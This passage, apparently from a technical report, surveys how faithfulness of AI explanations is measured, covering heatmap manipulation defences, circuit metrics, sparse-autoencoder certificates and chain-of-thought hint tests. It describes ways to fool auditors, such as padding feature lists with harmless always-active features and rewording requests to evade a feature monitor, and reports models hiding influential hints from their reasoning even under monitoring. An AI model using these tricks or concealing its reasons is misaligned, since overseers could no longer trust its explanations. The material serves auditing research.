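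Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, fine-tune a copy of a trained model to make its explanations harder to manipulate. For each training image, they use SmoothGrad to find the direction in which the output changes most. They move the image a short way in that direction, then take a step at right angles to it. They train the copy to give the same output after the sideways step as the original model gave before it. If the output depends only on movement in one direction, the gradient always points that way, and only its length can change.

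In the earlier rippled function, x₁ + 0.005 sin(1000x₂), the smoothed gradient points along x₁, so the sideways steps change only x₂. Training the copy to keep its output constant across those steps flattens the ripples that an attacker would use to change the gradient's direction.

Tang and colleagues compared their training method with the rounded activation units proposed by Dombrowski and colleagues. On FashionMNIST, under the strongest attack that tried to suppress the top pixels, the original and manipulated heatmaps had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the new training and 0.54 with rounded units alone. The overlap between their top pixels was 0.70 with the new training, so about three in ten still changed, compared with an overlap of 0.48 with rounded units alone. Accuracy was 87.0% when they trained against this attack and 88.4% when they trained against the weakest one. On MNIST,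 the improvements were smaller, rounded units alone did better in one case, and accuracy stayed at about 99%.

A more common defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to cause as many mistakes as possible. It is meant to protect predictions, but it also makes heatmaps concentrate on fewer pixels and change less when random noise is added to the image. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that it can make them less stable in another respect. They used a score called relative output stability, which is high, and therefore bad, if the explanation changes a lot while the model's output hardly changes. For input gradients, the results were:

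| Dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues proposed the smoothing in the last column as a remedy. It blurs the feature maps after the network's first block and adds the result to the originals, which dampens abrupt changes in the gradient. This improved the score on all three datasets but never restored it to its level under normal training. The pattern was the same for Integrated Gradients.

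The higher scores may partly come from how the measure works. It compares the change in the explanation with the change in the output, and adversarial training makes the output steadier, so the score can get worse even if the explanation changes no more than before. Still, an attacker who wants to alter a heatmap without changing the prediction needs a steady output and an explanation that can change, so an overseer shouldn't assume that adversarial training protects explanations.

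Adversarial training also reduced ordinary accuracy, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. With smoothing, accuracy on ImageNette fell further, to 66.6%. In a study, 65 participants rated the smoothed heatmaps as more trustworthy, which is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, not that they resist manipulation.

These training methods protect an honest developer from someone who tampers with the inputs, but they don't stop a developer from retraining the network to produce false heatmaps, as Heo and colleagues did.

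### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Cryptography can stop a provider from switching models between the decision and the explanation. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. If it later substitutes other weights, they won't match the code. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision and explanation, which lets an auditor verify that a particular calculation on the committed weights produced the stated result, without seeing the weights.

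This would prevent several of the tricks described above. A lender couldn't invent a reason or substitute a surrogate if the proof had to show that a specified method produced the explanation from the committed model. It also couldn't use a harmless model for the auditor and a biased one for customers if customers received proofs too and checked them against the same commitment.

The proof shows only that the provider did the calculation correctly. A lender could commit to a model with Slack and colleagues' scaffolding built in, run LIME honestly, and prove that it did so, even though the resulting explanation ranks the foil first. A network retrained to produce misleading heatmaps would also pass.

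A provider could also exploit the choice of settings. LIME generates its altered records at random, so a provider could run it with many seeds and prove only the result that suits it best. It could also choose a reference input for SHAP that makes a feature it wants to hide look irrelevant. To prevent this, the auditor or a published rule would have to fix the seed and the reference before the provider saw the results. Proving a calculation also usually takes far more computation than doing it, and a proof for LIME has to cover every query behind the explanation, which would be 5,000 model runs with Carmichael and Scheirer's settings.

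## How is faithfulness measured for explanations of a model's internal parts?

An auditor who has a model's weights can also ask which of its internal parts produce a behaviour. Researchers call this set of parts a circuit. They have often studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". To complete it correctly, the model has to pick "Mary", the person who isn't giving the apple.

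GPT-2 small contains 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 MLP layers, which process each word's information separately. Each component can pass its output to every later one. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) puts the number of these connections, or edges, at roughly 32,000. A circuit is a claim that a small share of these edges is enough to perform a given task.

### Keeping the circuit and replacing the rest

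The usual test resembles the sufficiency score for highlighted words. Researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and check whether the behaviour survives. In place of each ablated component's output, they can put:

- zeros
- the component's average activation over a set of prompts
- its activation on another prompt, often a contrasting one with a different answer, such as the same sentence with the names swapped
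- a constant that they have optimised to do as little damage as possible to the model's predictions.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. An average can also be a value that the component never outputs. For example, if a component outputs 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, its average is 0. Activations from another prompt are at least values that the component does produce, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) base their evaluations on them in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits.

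Researchers then compare the behaviour with the full model's. Let m measure how strongly the model favours the right answer, for example the score it gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

where m(∅) is the result when researchers replace every component. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −2 with everything replaced by activations from the contrasting prompt. A circuit with m = 2.8 then has a faithfulness of 4.8/6 = 0.8.

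The value can also exceed 1. A circuit with m = 4.6 has a faithfulness of 1.1, perhaps because it leaves out components that push towards "John". *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) does not cap values at 100% and calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference. By that rule alone, a circuit at 200% would count as faithful, although it behaves quite differently from the model. Khadka avoids this by measuring how far the circuit's probabilities for the next word diverge from the full model's, so a departure in either direction lowers the score and 1 is the maximum.

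Many researchers also run the reverse test, replacing the circuit and keeping the rest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit scores 1 when it works alone and 0 when it is the only part missing. The two tests can disagree for the same reason that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did on the film review. If the model has a backup for the circuit, the behaviour will survive when the circuit is replaced.

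A circuit should also beat a random set of edges of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 such sets, and every circuit ranked above all 100.

These extra checks matter most when a program has searched for the circuit by maximising its faithfulness, because the search may exploit flaws in the score. Khadka trained such a program and tested it on seven behaviours not used in its training. The same number of random edges preserved none of the behaviour, and removing the circuit from the full model destroyed almost all of it. For six of the behaviours, earlier researchers had identified 44 important components by hand, and the program's circuits contained 42 of them. This agreement is better evidence than the score alone, although the earlier researchers also relied on ablation.

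### Scoring across circuit sizes

A circuit that contains the whole model has a faithfulness of exactly 1 and explains nothing. Whether a smaller circuit does well depends partly on how many edges the researcher chose to keep. Mueller and colleagues therefore have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plot faithfulness against size. They compute two numbers from the curve:

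CPR = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

Higher is better for the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), while 0 is best for the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD). Both use the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the average of two neighbouring values by the difference between their circuit sizes.

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.6 with 10% of the edges, 1.1 with 50% and 1.0 with all of them. From 10% upwards, the two measures are

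CPR = 0.4 × (0.6 + 1.1)/2 + 0.5 × (1.1 + 1.0)/2 = 0.34 + 0.525 = 0.865

CMD = 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.1)/2 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125

(If you join the points with straight lines and measure the area exactly, the CMD is about 0.093, because the line crosses 1 between the first two points.)

Changing only the middle value shows how the measures treat a result above 1:

| Faithfulness with 50% of edges | CPR (high is good) | CMD (low is good) |
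|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.125 |
| 1.0 | 0.820 | 0.080 |
| 1.1 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

A rise from 1.0 to 1.1 improves the CPR because the circuit favours the right answer more strongly. It worsens the CMD as much as a fall to 0.9 would, because both changes take the circuit equally far from the full model.

Mueller and colleagues introduced two measures, CPR and CMD, because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals. CPR is for finding the components that help with a task, while CMD is for describing everything the model does on the task, including the parts that work against the right answer. CMD is therefore closer to what faithfulness means for other kinds of explanation.

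Neither measure gives much weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to understand. Seven of the ten circuit sizes include 10% of the edges or fewer, but together they cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a score that gives small circuits more weight and a measure of what happens when researchers remove the circuit.

### How the replacement changes the verdict

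All of these numbers depend on what researchers put in place of the missing components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation could greatly alter the scores. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, and that the ablation helps determine which task the circuit has to perform. For example, if the contrasting prompt swaps Mary and John, the circuit has to tell the two apart, whereas if it contains a random name instead, the circuit only has to favour Mary over a name that never appeared in the sentence.

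An invented model shows how the choice can reverse a ranking. Its output is

max(0, A + B − 5) + D

and a higher output means a stronger preference for "Mary". When Mary is the right answer, A is 3 and D is 1. When John is, both are 0. Component B outputs 5 on every prompt. On a prompt where the answer is Mary, the full model outputs 4, of which 3 comes through A and 1 through D. If half of the prompts have each answer, two circuits of one component each get these faithfulness values:

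| Replacement for everything else | Circuit A | Circuit D |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0.25 |
| Averages | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Activations from a prompt where the answer is John | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When the components outside the circuit are set to zero, A alone scores 0 because it can't reach the threshold of 5 without B. Adding B to the circuit raises the score to 0.75. B carries no information about who should receive the apple, but the computation fails without it. B therefore belongs in the explanation if the explanation should cover everything the computation needs, but not if it should cover only what distinguishes one prompt from another.

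Mueller and colleagues' benchmark contains a real example of a method doing well because it shares the test's assumptions. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much replacing each edge would change the output. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, EAP did best when it assumed replacements from contrasting prompts, with a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for averages and 0.30 for optimised constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this result because the benchmark also tests circuits with contrasting prompts. The advantage disappeared in a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit. There they measured how often a method ranks an edge in the known circuit above one outside it, and EAP scored 0.73 with contrasting prompts, 0.78 with averages and 0.77 with optimised constants. This result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that much of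 the difference on GPT-2 comes from matching the test.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, respond by reporting several results side by side. Their software library, CircuitKIT, runs six checks on a circuit:

1. Does the behaviour survive when the rest of the model gets activations from a contrasting prompt?
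2. Does it survive when the rest gets zeros or averages? The library can report each version.
3. Does the search find a similar circuit in a different sample of prompts?
4. Does the circuit still work when someone rewords the prompts or adds irrelevant sentences?
5. Does it beat random circuits, and circuits made of the components with the largest weights, at the same size?
6. Does it work on a related task?

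CircuitKIT keeps negative scores, which occur when the isolated circuit favours the wrong answer more than the baseline does. It reports no score if the full model and the baseline behave almost the same, because the formula would then divide by nearly zero.

Reporting several ablations makes it harder to publish only the most favorable result, as Wickstrøm and colleagues' dishonest evaluator did with heatmap settings. But a user who saw circuit A score 0 with zeros and 0.75 with averages would still have to decide which result to believe, and so whether B belongs in the explanation. There is no agreed standard for such decisions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a common evaluation framework with five dimensions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals.

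### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

Scores that depend on the ablation would be acceptable if all ablations at least ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing circuits of equal size, so that no circuit could score higher just by keeping more of the model.

Geng and colleagues started from known circuits for 14 tasks. Four came from published studies of pretrained language models: the Mary-and-John task, choosing a plausible end year for a war, completing the documentation of a Python function, and forming acronyms. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small models built to contain specified circuits. Geng and colleagues altered each circuit by replacing between one component and 75% of its components with the same number from outside it, making up to 30 random versions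 at each level. No search algorithm chose these circuits, so any mistake in ranking them had to come from the evaluation.

They measured each circuit in two ways:

- Faithfulness was the closeness of the circuit's output probabilities to the full model's on 100 prompts. They computed it separately with zeros, averages and activations from other prompts.
- Behaviour was the share of the full model's answers that the circuit reproduced on 100 different prompts. For the year task, it was the share of the circuit's answers that were valid. This test always used activations from other prompts.

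They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score reproduced less of the behaviour. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the altered circuits. The number in brackets is how many percentage points less of the behaviour the higher-scoring circuit reproduced, on average, in those pairs.

| Task | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
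| Mary and John | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| End year | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the ten InterpBench models, the rates ranged from 0.7% to 16.3% with activations from other prompts, from 1.1% to 21.6% with averages, and from 8.4% to 70.2% with zeros. On the year task, using zeros to choose between two altered circuits was less accurate than choosing at random.

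The rates for zeros are high partly because the behaviour test, which was the standard for comparison, used activations from other prompts. A faithfulness score that did the same was likely to agree with it more often. In the invented model, the zero test and the behaviour test would also rank A and D differently, and someone who wanted the explanation to include B could defend the zero test.

That defence doesn't work for some of the InterpBench models, where researchers know the right circuit. In one of them, the altered circuit scored higher with zeros than the known one in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit reproduced an average of 61 percentage points less of the model's behaviour.

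The rates for activations from other prompts are a fairer test of the score because both tests used the same kind of replacement. Most of these mistakes were small, and on the four language-model tasks, half of the misranked pairs differed by no more than one percentage point. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three sources of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a point is three answers out of 300. Some of these small misrankings are probably due to chance. But 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs differed by at least five points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

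Changing the formula didn't help much. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by the right answer's lead over the alternatives, once using the model's raw scores and once using its probabilities. On the four language-model tasks, all three measures favoured the worse circuit in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons, so agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right.

The same problem occurred with circuits from four automatic search methods, including EAP and ACDC. ACDC removes edges as long as the behaviour stays nearly the same. On the language-model tasks, the scores misranked 18.0% of pairs when they used activations from other prompts, 27.6% when they used averages and 41.2% when they used zeros. The rate with activations from other prompts ranged from 13.2% to 24.4% across search methods. These mistakes were more frequent than with the altered circuits, but the average loss was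 only about 1 to 2 percentage points of behaviour, perhaps because each method's circuits tended to be similar in quality.

Circuits can also be poor even when they are ranked correctly. The published circuit for Python documentation reproduced only 34% of the model's answers, and some of the search methods did slightly better on average.

### Restoring some of the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The circuit's components keep working during the test, but the test replaces the signals they receive from outside the circuit. A circuit may then score well because it still works with the replacements, as D did in the invented model, while a more important one may fail because it depended on the original signals, as A did.

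To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. The circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points, and the mistake also occurred on new prompts. They then gave both circuits some of the signals the full model produces on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair and checked the successful ones on new prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher score on both the original and the new prompts.

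In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore the inputs to about 5% of the receiving components, typically a single component with 17 incoming edges. Activations from other prompts caused the same problem as artificial values, since 49 of the 50 pairs with that kind of replacement were among the 96. An activation that is normal on its original prompt can still disrupt a computation on another.

This is good evidence that the replacements contributed to these mistakes, but restoring signals isn't a better way to score circuits. With 50 attempts per pair, a tester could probably turn some correct rankings into wrong ones too. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may also supply information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself. They add that their behaviour test is also limited, because a circuit can give the same answers as the model without containing the mechanism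 that the model used.

### Networks that stand in for a layer

Circuits show where a computation happens but not always what it means, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a replacement network to imitate part of the model using features that are easier to label. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a layer's activity from such features, and transcoders use them to imitate the output of an MLP layer. Another language model usually writes a label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it. These labels describe the replacement network, which may differ from the layer it imitates.

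*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how well these features survive rewording, using nine replacement networks for five small language models. It compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. When one word was replaced with a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 features stayed in the top 20 (an overlap score of 0.37 to 0.79, averaged over layers). When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, roughly 5 to 14 did (0.13 to 0.54).

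In Ladner and Althoff's main example, an auditor screens requests by the features they activate in the model. One request asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and four of its eight most active features concern biology. After the attack, none of those four is in the top eight, and the auditor might let the request through. However, the attack was stronger than replacing "someone" with "somebody". Ladner and Althoff searched the range of activations around such rewordings for the point that most suppressed the biology features, and there may be no actual sentence that produces it.

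The features might also change because the model's behavior changes. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time. The new features could then be accurate, as could the changed heatmaps in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. Stable features aren't necessarily faithful either, since a replacement network could show the same harmless features regardless of what the model did.

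### What a certificate would guarantee

Ladner and Althoff therefore compare the replacement's output with the output of the layer it replaces. For a transcoder, they call the two δ-equivalent on a set of activations H if

|layer(h) − replacement(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in H

For a sparse autoencoder, the measure compares the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The requirement applies to every point in the set, including untested activations.

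A replacement for a layer can pass ordinary tests and still diverge from the layer on other inputs. Suppose the layer computes max(0, x) and the replacement computes x/2 + ¼. If the test sentences produce x = −½ and x = ½, both give 0 for the first and ½ for the second. But if a reworded sentence produces x = 0, the layer outputs 0 and the replacement outputs ¼. Ordinary training fits the replacement to normal text and doesn't limit how far it can diverge on other inputs.

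For inputs between −½ and ½, the largest gap between the two outputs is ¼, but a tester usually can't compute this value exactly for a real network and has to bound it from both sides. An attack that tries x = 0.2 finds a gap of 0.15, so the largest gap is at least 0.15. A verifier calculates with whole ranges of inputs to get an upper bound. Here it could establish that both outputs always lie between 0 and ½, which gives a loose but certain upper bound of ½ on the gap.

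Ladner and Althoff prove that their verifier is sound when the set of activations is a box, where each coordinate has its own range. If the verifier confirms a value of δ, no activation in the box produces a gap larger than δ. It can fail to confirm a correct δ because it overestimates the range of possible outputs. The calculation took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the confirmed δ was typically below 1. This isn't very reassuring, since rewording shifted the model's own activity by similar amounts. The gaps were larger in later layers and generally larger for transcoders. Attacks also found larger gaps in later layers, so the trend isn't only a result of the verifier being conservative.

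They then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of possible gaps. The guaranteed bound fell by about 90%, and the network used 81% fewer active features, an average of 13.9 per input. But they could guarantee a place in the top 20 after rewording for only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features. They attribute this mainly to the instability of GPT-2 itself.

A certificate of this kind covers one layer and the neighbourhood of one sentence. Certifying a whole model would require proving that each layer's outputs stay inside the box that the next layer's certificate covers. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of five at layer 6 of GPT-2. A δ that looks small can also allow a large total error, because GPT-2's activity has 768 coordinates and an error of up to 1 in each could add up to a vector of length 27.7.

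The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the feature labels are right, or that the replacement has a feature for every dangerous concept. A dishonest developer could add 20 harmlessly labeled features that are always strongly active but don't affect the replacement's output. δ would not change, and the list of the 20 most active features would stay the same under rewording, but an auditor who read only that list would learn nothing about the model. Ranking the features by their effect on the output would expose the trick.

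## How is faithfulness measured when a model explains itself in words?

Anyone can read a language model's chain of thought without access to the weights. But the chain of thought may leave out something that affected the decision, as the loan officer's remarks about debt showed. Researchers test for this in three main ways. They plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it, damage the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or make the model unlearn something the reasoning relies on.

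### Planting a hint

In the hint test, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint presumably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that models rarely mentioned what had biased them. Anthropic researchers repeated the test in April 2025 on models that reason at length before answering. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints 39% of the time, as cited in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026).

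Young's own results for DeepSeek-R1 were 94.8% and 74.8%, depending on what counted as an acknowledgement. The prompts and the version of the model differed from Anthropic's, which makes the 39% hard to compare, but the two higher figures come from the same responses. Young collected 10,276 responses in which 12 open-weight models had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint, and classified them in three ways:

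- **Patterns:** a program searches the reasoning for phrases that refer to the hint.
- **Patterns and judges:** if the program finds nothing, three language models vote on whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.
- **Sonnet:** Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

| Model | Patterns | Patterns and judges | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
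| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the two-stage procedure of patterns and judges but seventh by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The methods disagree most about hints that appeal to a person's opinion, where patterns and judges found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of responses and Sonnet in 53.9%. *Lie to Me* (2026), which uses the same two-stage procedure, lists "stanford professor" among its patterns, so reasoning such as "a Stanford professor chose B, but I should work this out myself" would count as an acknowledgement even though it denies that the hint mattered. Young doesn't claim that any of the methods is correct, and recommends reporting the range.

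A model may also switch to the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint, because it can give different answers when asked the same question twice. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave models a hint to the right answer on problems they had just got wrong. They then retested Llama-3.1-8B without the hint on the problems where it had switched to the right answer without mentioning the hint. It solved 59% of them, so many of the switches might have happened without the hint.

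Even if the hint did cause the switch, reasoning that doesn't mention it may still be partly faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out the hint words doesn't by itself prove the reasoning unfaithful. A hint can influence which argument the model writes, and that argument can then lead to the answer. The written steps would be part of the cause, but a reader would not learn why the model wrote them.

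### Hints that arrive through a tool

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a model working as an agent can also be influenced by the emails, files and search results it reads. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about a user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative, before asking for an opinion. The information came from the user's message or a tool, as either a summary or raw material such as emails. When an answer matched the user's leanings, another model checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

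All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the leanings from raw material. The gap between the tool and user-message conditions ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

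Some of the matching answers may be coincidences. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model took no firm position without the information, but a model that then takes one of two sides will sometimes pick the user's by chance. If information from a tool influences the model less, a larger share of the matches would be coincidences, where the model has no influence to disclose. This could explain part of the gap, but the result still suggests that a good score on the usual hint test is weak evidence of what an agent will disclose.

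### Damaging the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. Suppose a pack of three pens costs $2 and the question is how much 12 pens cost. The model writes "12 pens are four packs. Four packs cost $8" and answers $8. A tester can damage this reasoning in several ways:

- cut it off after "four packs" and ask for the answer immediately
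- change "four packs" to "five packs" and let the model continue
- replace all of it with dots.

If altering a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the model was relying on that reasoning. As a control, the tester can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, which should leave the answer the same.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous. If the model still answers $8 after reading "five packs", its answer may never have depended on the written reasoning, or the model may have corrected the mistake by solving the problem again. A changed answer can also mislead. A model that picks B because of a hint may write an argument for B that doesn't mention the hint. If damaging that argument changes the model's answer, the test still counts the argument as faithful. A row of dots in place of reasoning is an unusual input, so the problem of off-manifold inputs applies here too.

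### Unlearning a step

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposed changing the model instead of the text. The model is trained to unlearn the information in one reasoning step, so it can't use that information to solve the problem again. The researchers then check whether the answer changes.

For example, one test question asks for a good way to improve one's health, and the right answer is a spa trip. If the reasoning says that rest is good for health, the tester makes the model unlearn that fact. If the model then picks a different answer, its original answer probably relied on that fact.

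Under the original rule, reasoning is faithful if at least one of its steps changes the answer when unlearned, so a ten-step chain can pass because of a single step. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a score for the share of steps that change the answer, which would be 0.1 for that chain.

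The unlearning test covers only the steps written in the reasoning, so it can't detect the influence of a hint that the reasoning leaves out. It can also miss a step that the model used if the model can reach the same answer another way. Unlearning can also damage more than the step being tested. Sun and colleagues point out that it works poorly for arithmetic and code, because a model that unlearns a number or an operator may fail at unrelated problems.

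### A score that ranked reasoning backwards

Angdembay and colleagues compared several automatic scores with human judgements. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of reasoning by four language models that people have labelled faithful or unfaithful. One of the scores is a standard version of the damage test, which deletes one step at a time:

score = average over steps of |P(answer given all steps) − P(answer given all steps but one)|

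A high score means that the answer depends on the written steps, which should be a sign of faithfulness.

They measured how well a score separates the two groups with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen faithful example above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a score that ranks every pair the wrong way round has 0. If two faithful chains score 0.1 and 0.3 and two unfaithful ones score 0.2 and 0.5, only one of the four possible pairs (0.3 against 0.2) is in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.25.

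The step-deletion score had an AUROC of 0.349 (95% confidence interval 0.305 to 0.389), so it preferred the unfaithful reasoning in about 65% of pairs. When the model's answer was correct, the AUROC was 0.333. When the answer was wrong, it was 0.470, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The average scores show where the problem lies:

| Answer | Human label | Average step-deletion score |
|---|---|---|
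| Correct | Faithful | 0.230 |
| Correct | Unfaithful | 0.405 |
| Wrong | Faithful | 0.371 |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | 0.397 |

Faithful reasoning with a correct answer scores lowest by a wide margin. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, so deleting one changes little. If the model settled on an answer for some other reason and wrote an argument to fit, the answer may depend more on that argument, so deleting a step has a larger effect. The score measures whether the steps are necessary for the answer, as comprehensiveness does for highlighted words, so reasoning can score low even if it describes what the model did.

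The human labels could also be wrong. Annotators can't see the model's computation, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, and they probably knew which answers were correct. Angdembay and colleagues repeated the test with labels that didn't depend on human judgement. They counted reasoning as unfaithful if the model had switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and as genuine if it had solved the problem unaided. The score was again inverted, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. But all the genuine reasoning came from problems the models could solve without help, where deletions should matter little. The researchers acknowledge that the result supports their explanation of the inversion more than it independently confirms that the score tracks unfaithfulness.

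### Unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers

Reversing the step-deletion score would raise its AUROC to 0.651. An auditor who knew only whether each answer was wrong would do better, at 0.696, because 69% of the unfaithful reasoning in the collection led to wrong answers (about 52% in an earlier version of the data). Among wrong answers alone, none of the automatic scores that Angdembay and colleagues tried detectably distinguished honest mistakes from unfaithful reasoning.

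GPT-4o-mini did better as a judge, with an AUROC of 0.782. It read the question and the reasoning but not the correct answer. It too did worse on wrong answers (0.679) than on correct ones (0.830).

The models' internal activity contained some further information. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B separated honest mistakes from unfaithful ones with an AUROC of about 0.67, and its results were almost uncorrelated with the judge's. The same method found nothing significant in Qwen-2.5-7B. For correct answers, the probe worked on Qwen but not detectably on Llama. These samples were small, with only 26 unfaithful examples among Llama's correct answers, so the difference between the models may not be real.

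Training such detectors requires many examples of unfaithful reasoning, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model the answer and ask for a convincing derivation. Probes recognised these staged derivations in all seven models tested, but probes trained on them did not detectably work on reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on unmentioned hints carried over in some cases, such as Llama's wrong answers. A detector can therefore do very well on staged examples and still miss unfaithful reasoning that models produce on their own.

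### Testing the scores on known cases

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) avoids human labels by using tasks where the output shows which intermediate steps must have produced it. As an invented example, suppose one method of solving a puzzle gives 12 and another gives 15. If a model answers 15 but its reasoning describes the method that gives 12, the reasoning is unfaithful.

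One study labelled 3,066 chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks and tested the prominent faithfulness scores. Most did little better than chance, and they got worse as the reasoning got longer. The best score for whole chains reached an AUROC of 0.70, and a different score was best for single steps, at 0.59. Neither did well in the other setting.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* edits what a model has learned to create test cases where it is known which explanation should be more faithful. For example, if researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an explanation that relies on Rome should be more faithful than one that relies on Paris. Angdembay and colleagues cite this work as finding that prominent faithfulness scores often fail to beat a random baseline. The method assumes that the edit changes the information the model uses, so a failed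 edit would make a good score look bad.

### Does training for one score improve the others?

If several tests measure the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the rest. Sun and colleagues tested this idea with three small language models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They generated several chains of thought per question, scored them with one test, and trained the model on the best ones. In some runs, the training also contrasted the best with the worst. They then measured the effect on six scores: four versions of the damage test, the unlearning test, and CC-SHAP, which measures whether the same input words influence the answer and the reasoning.

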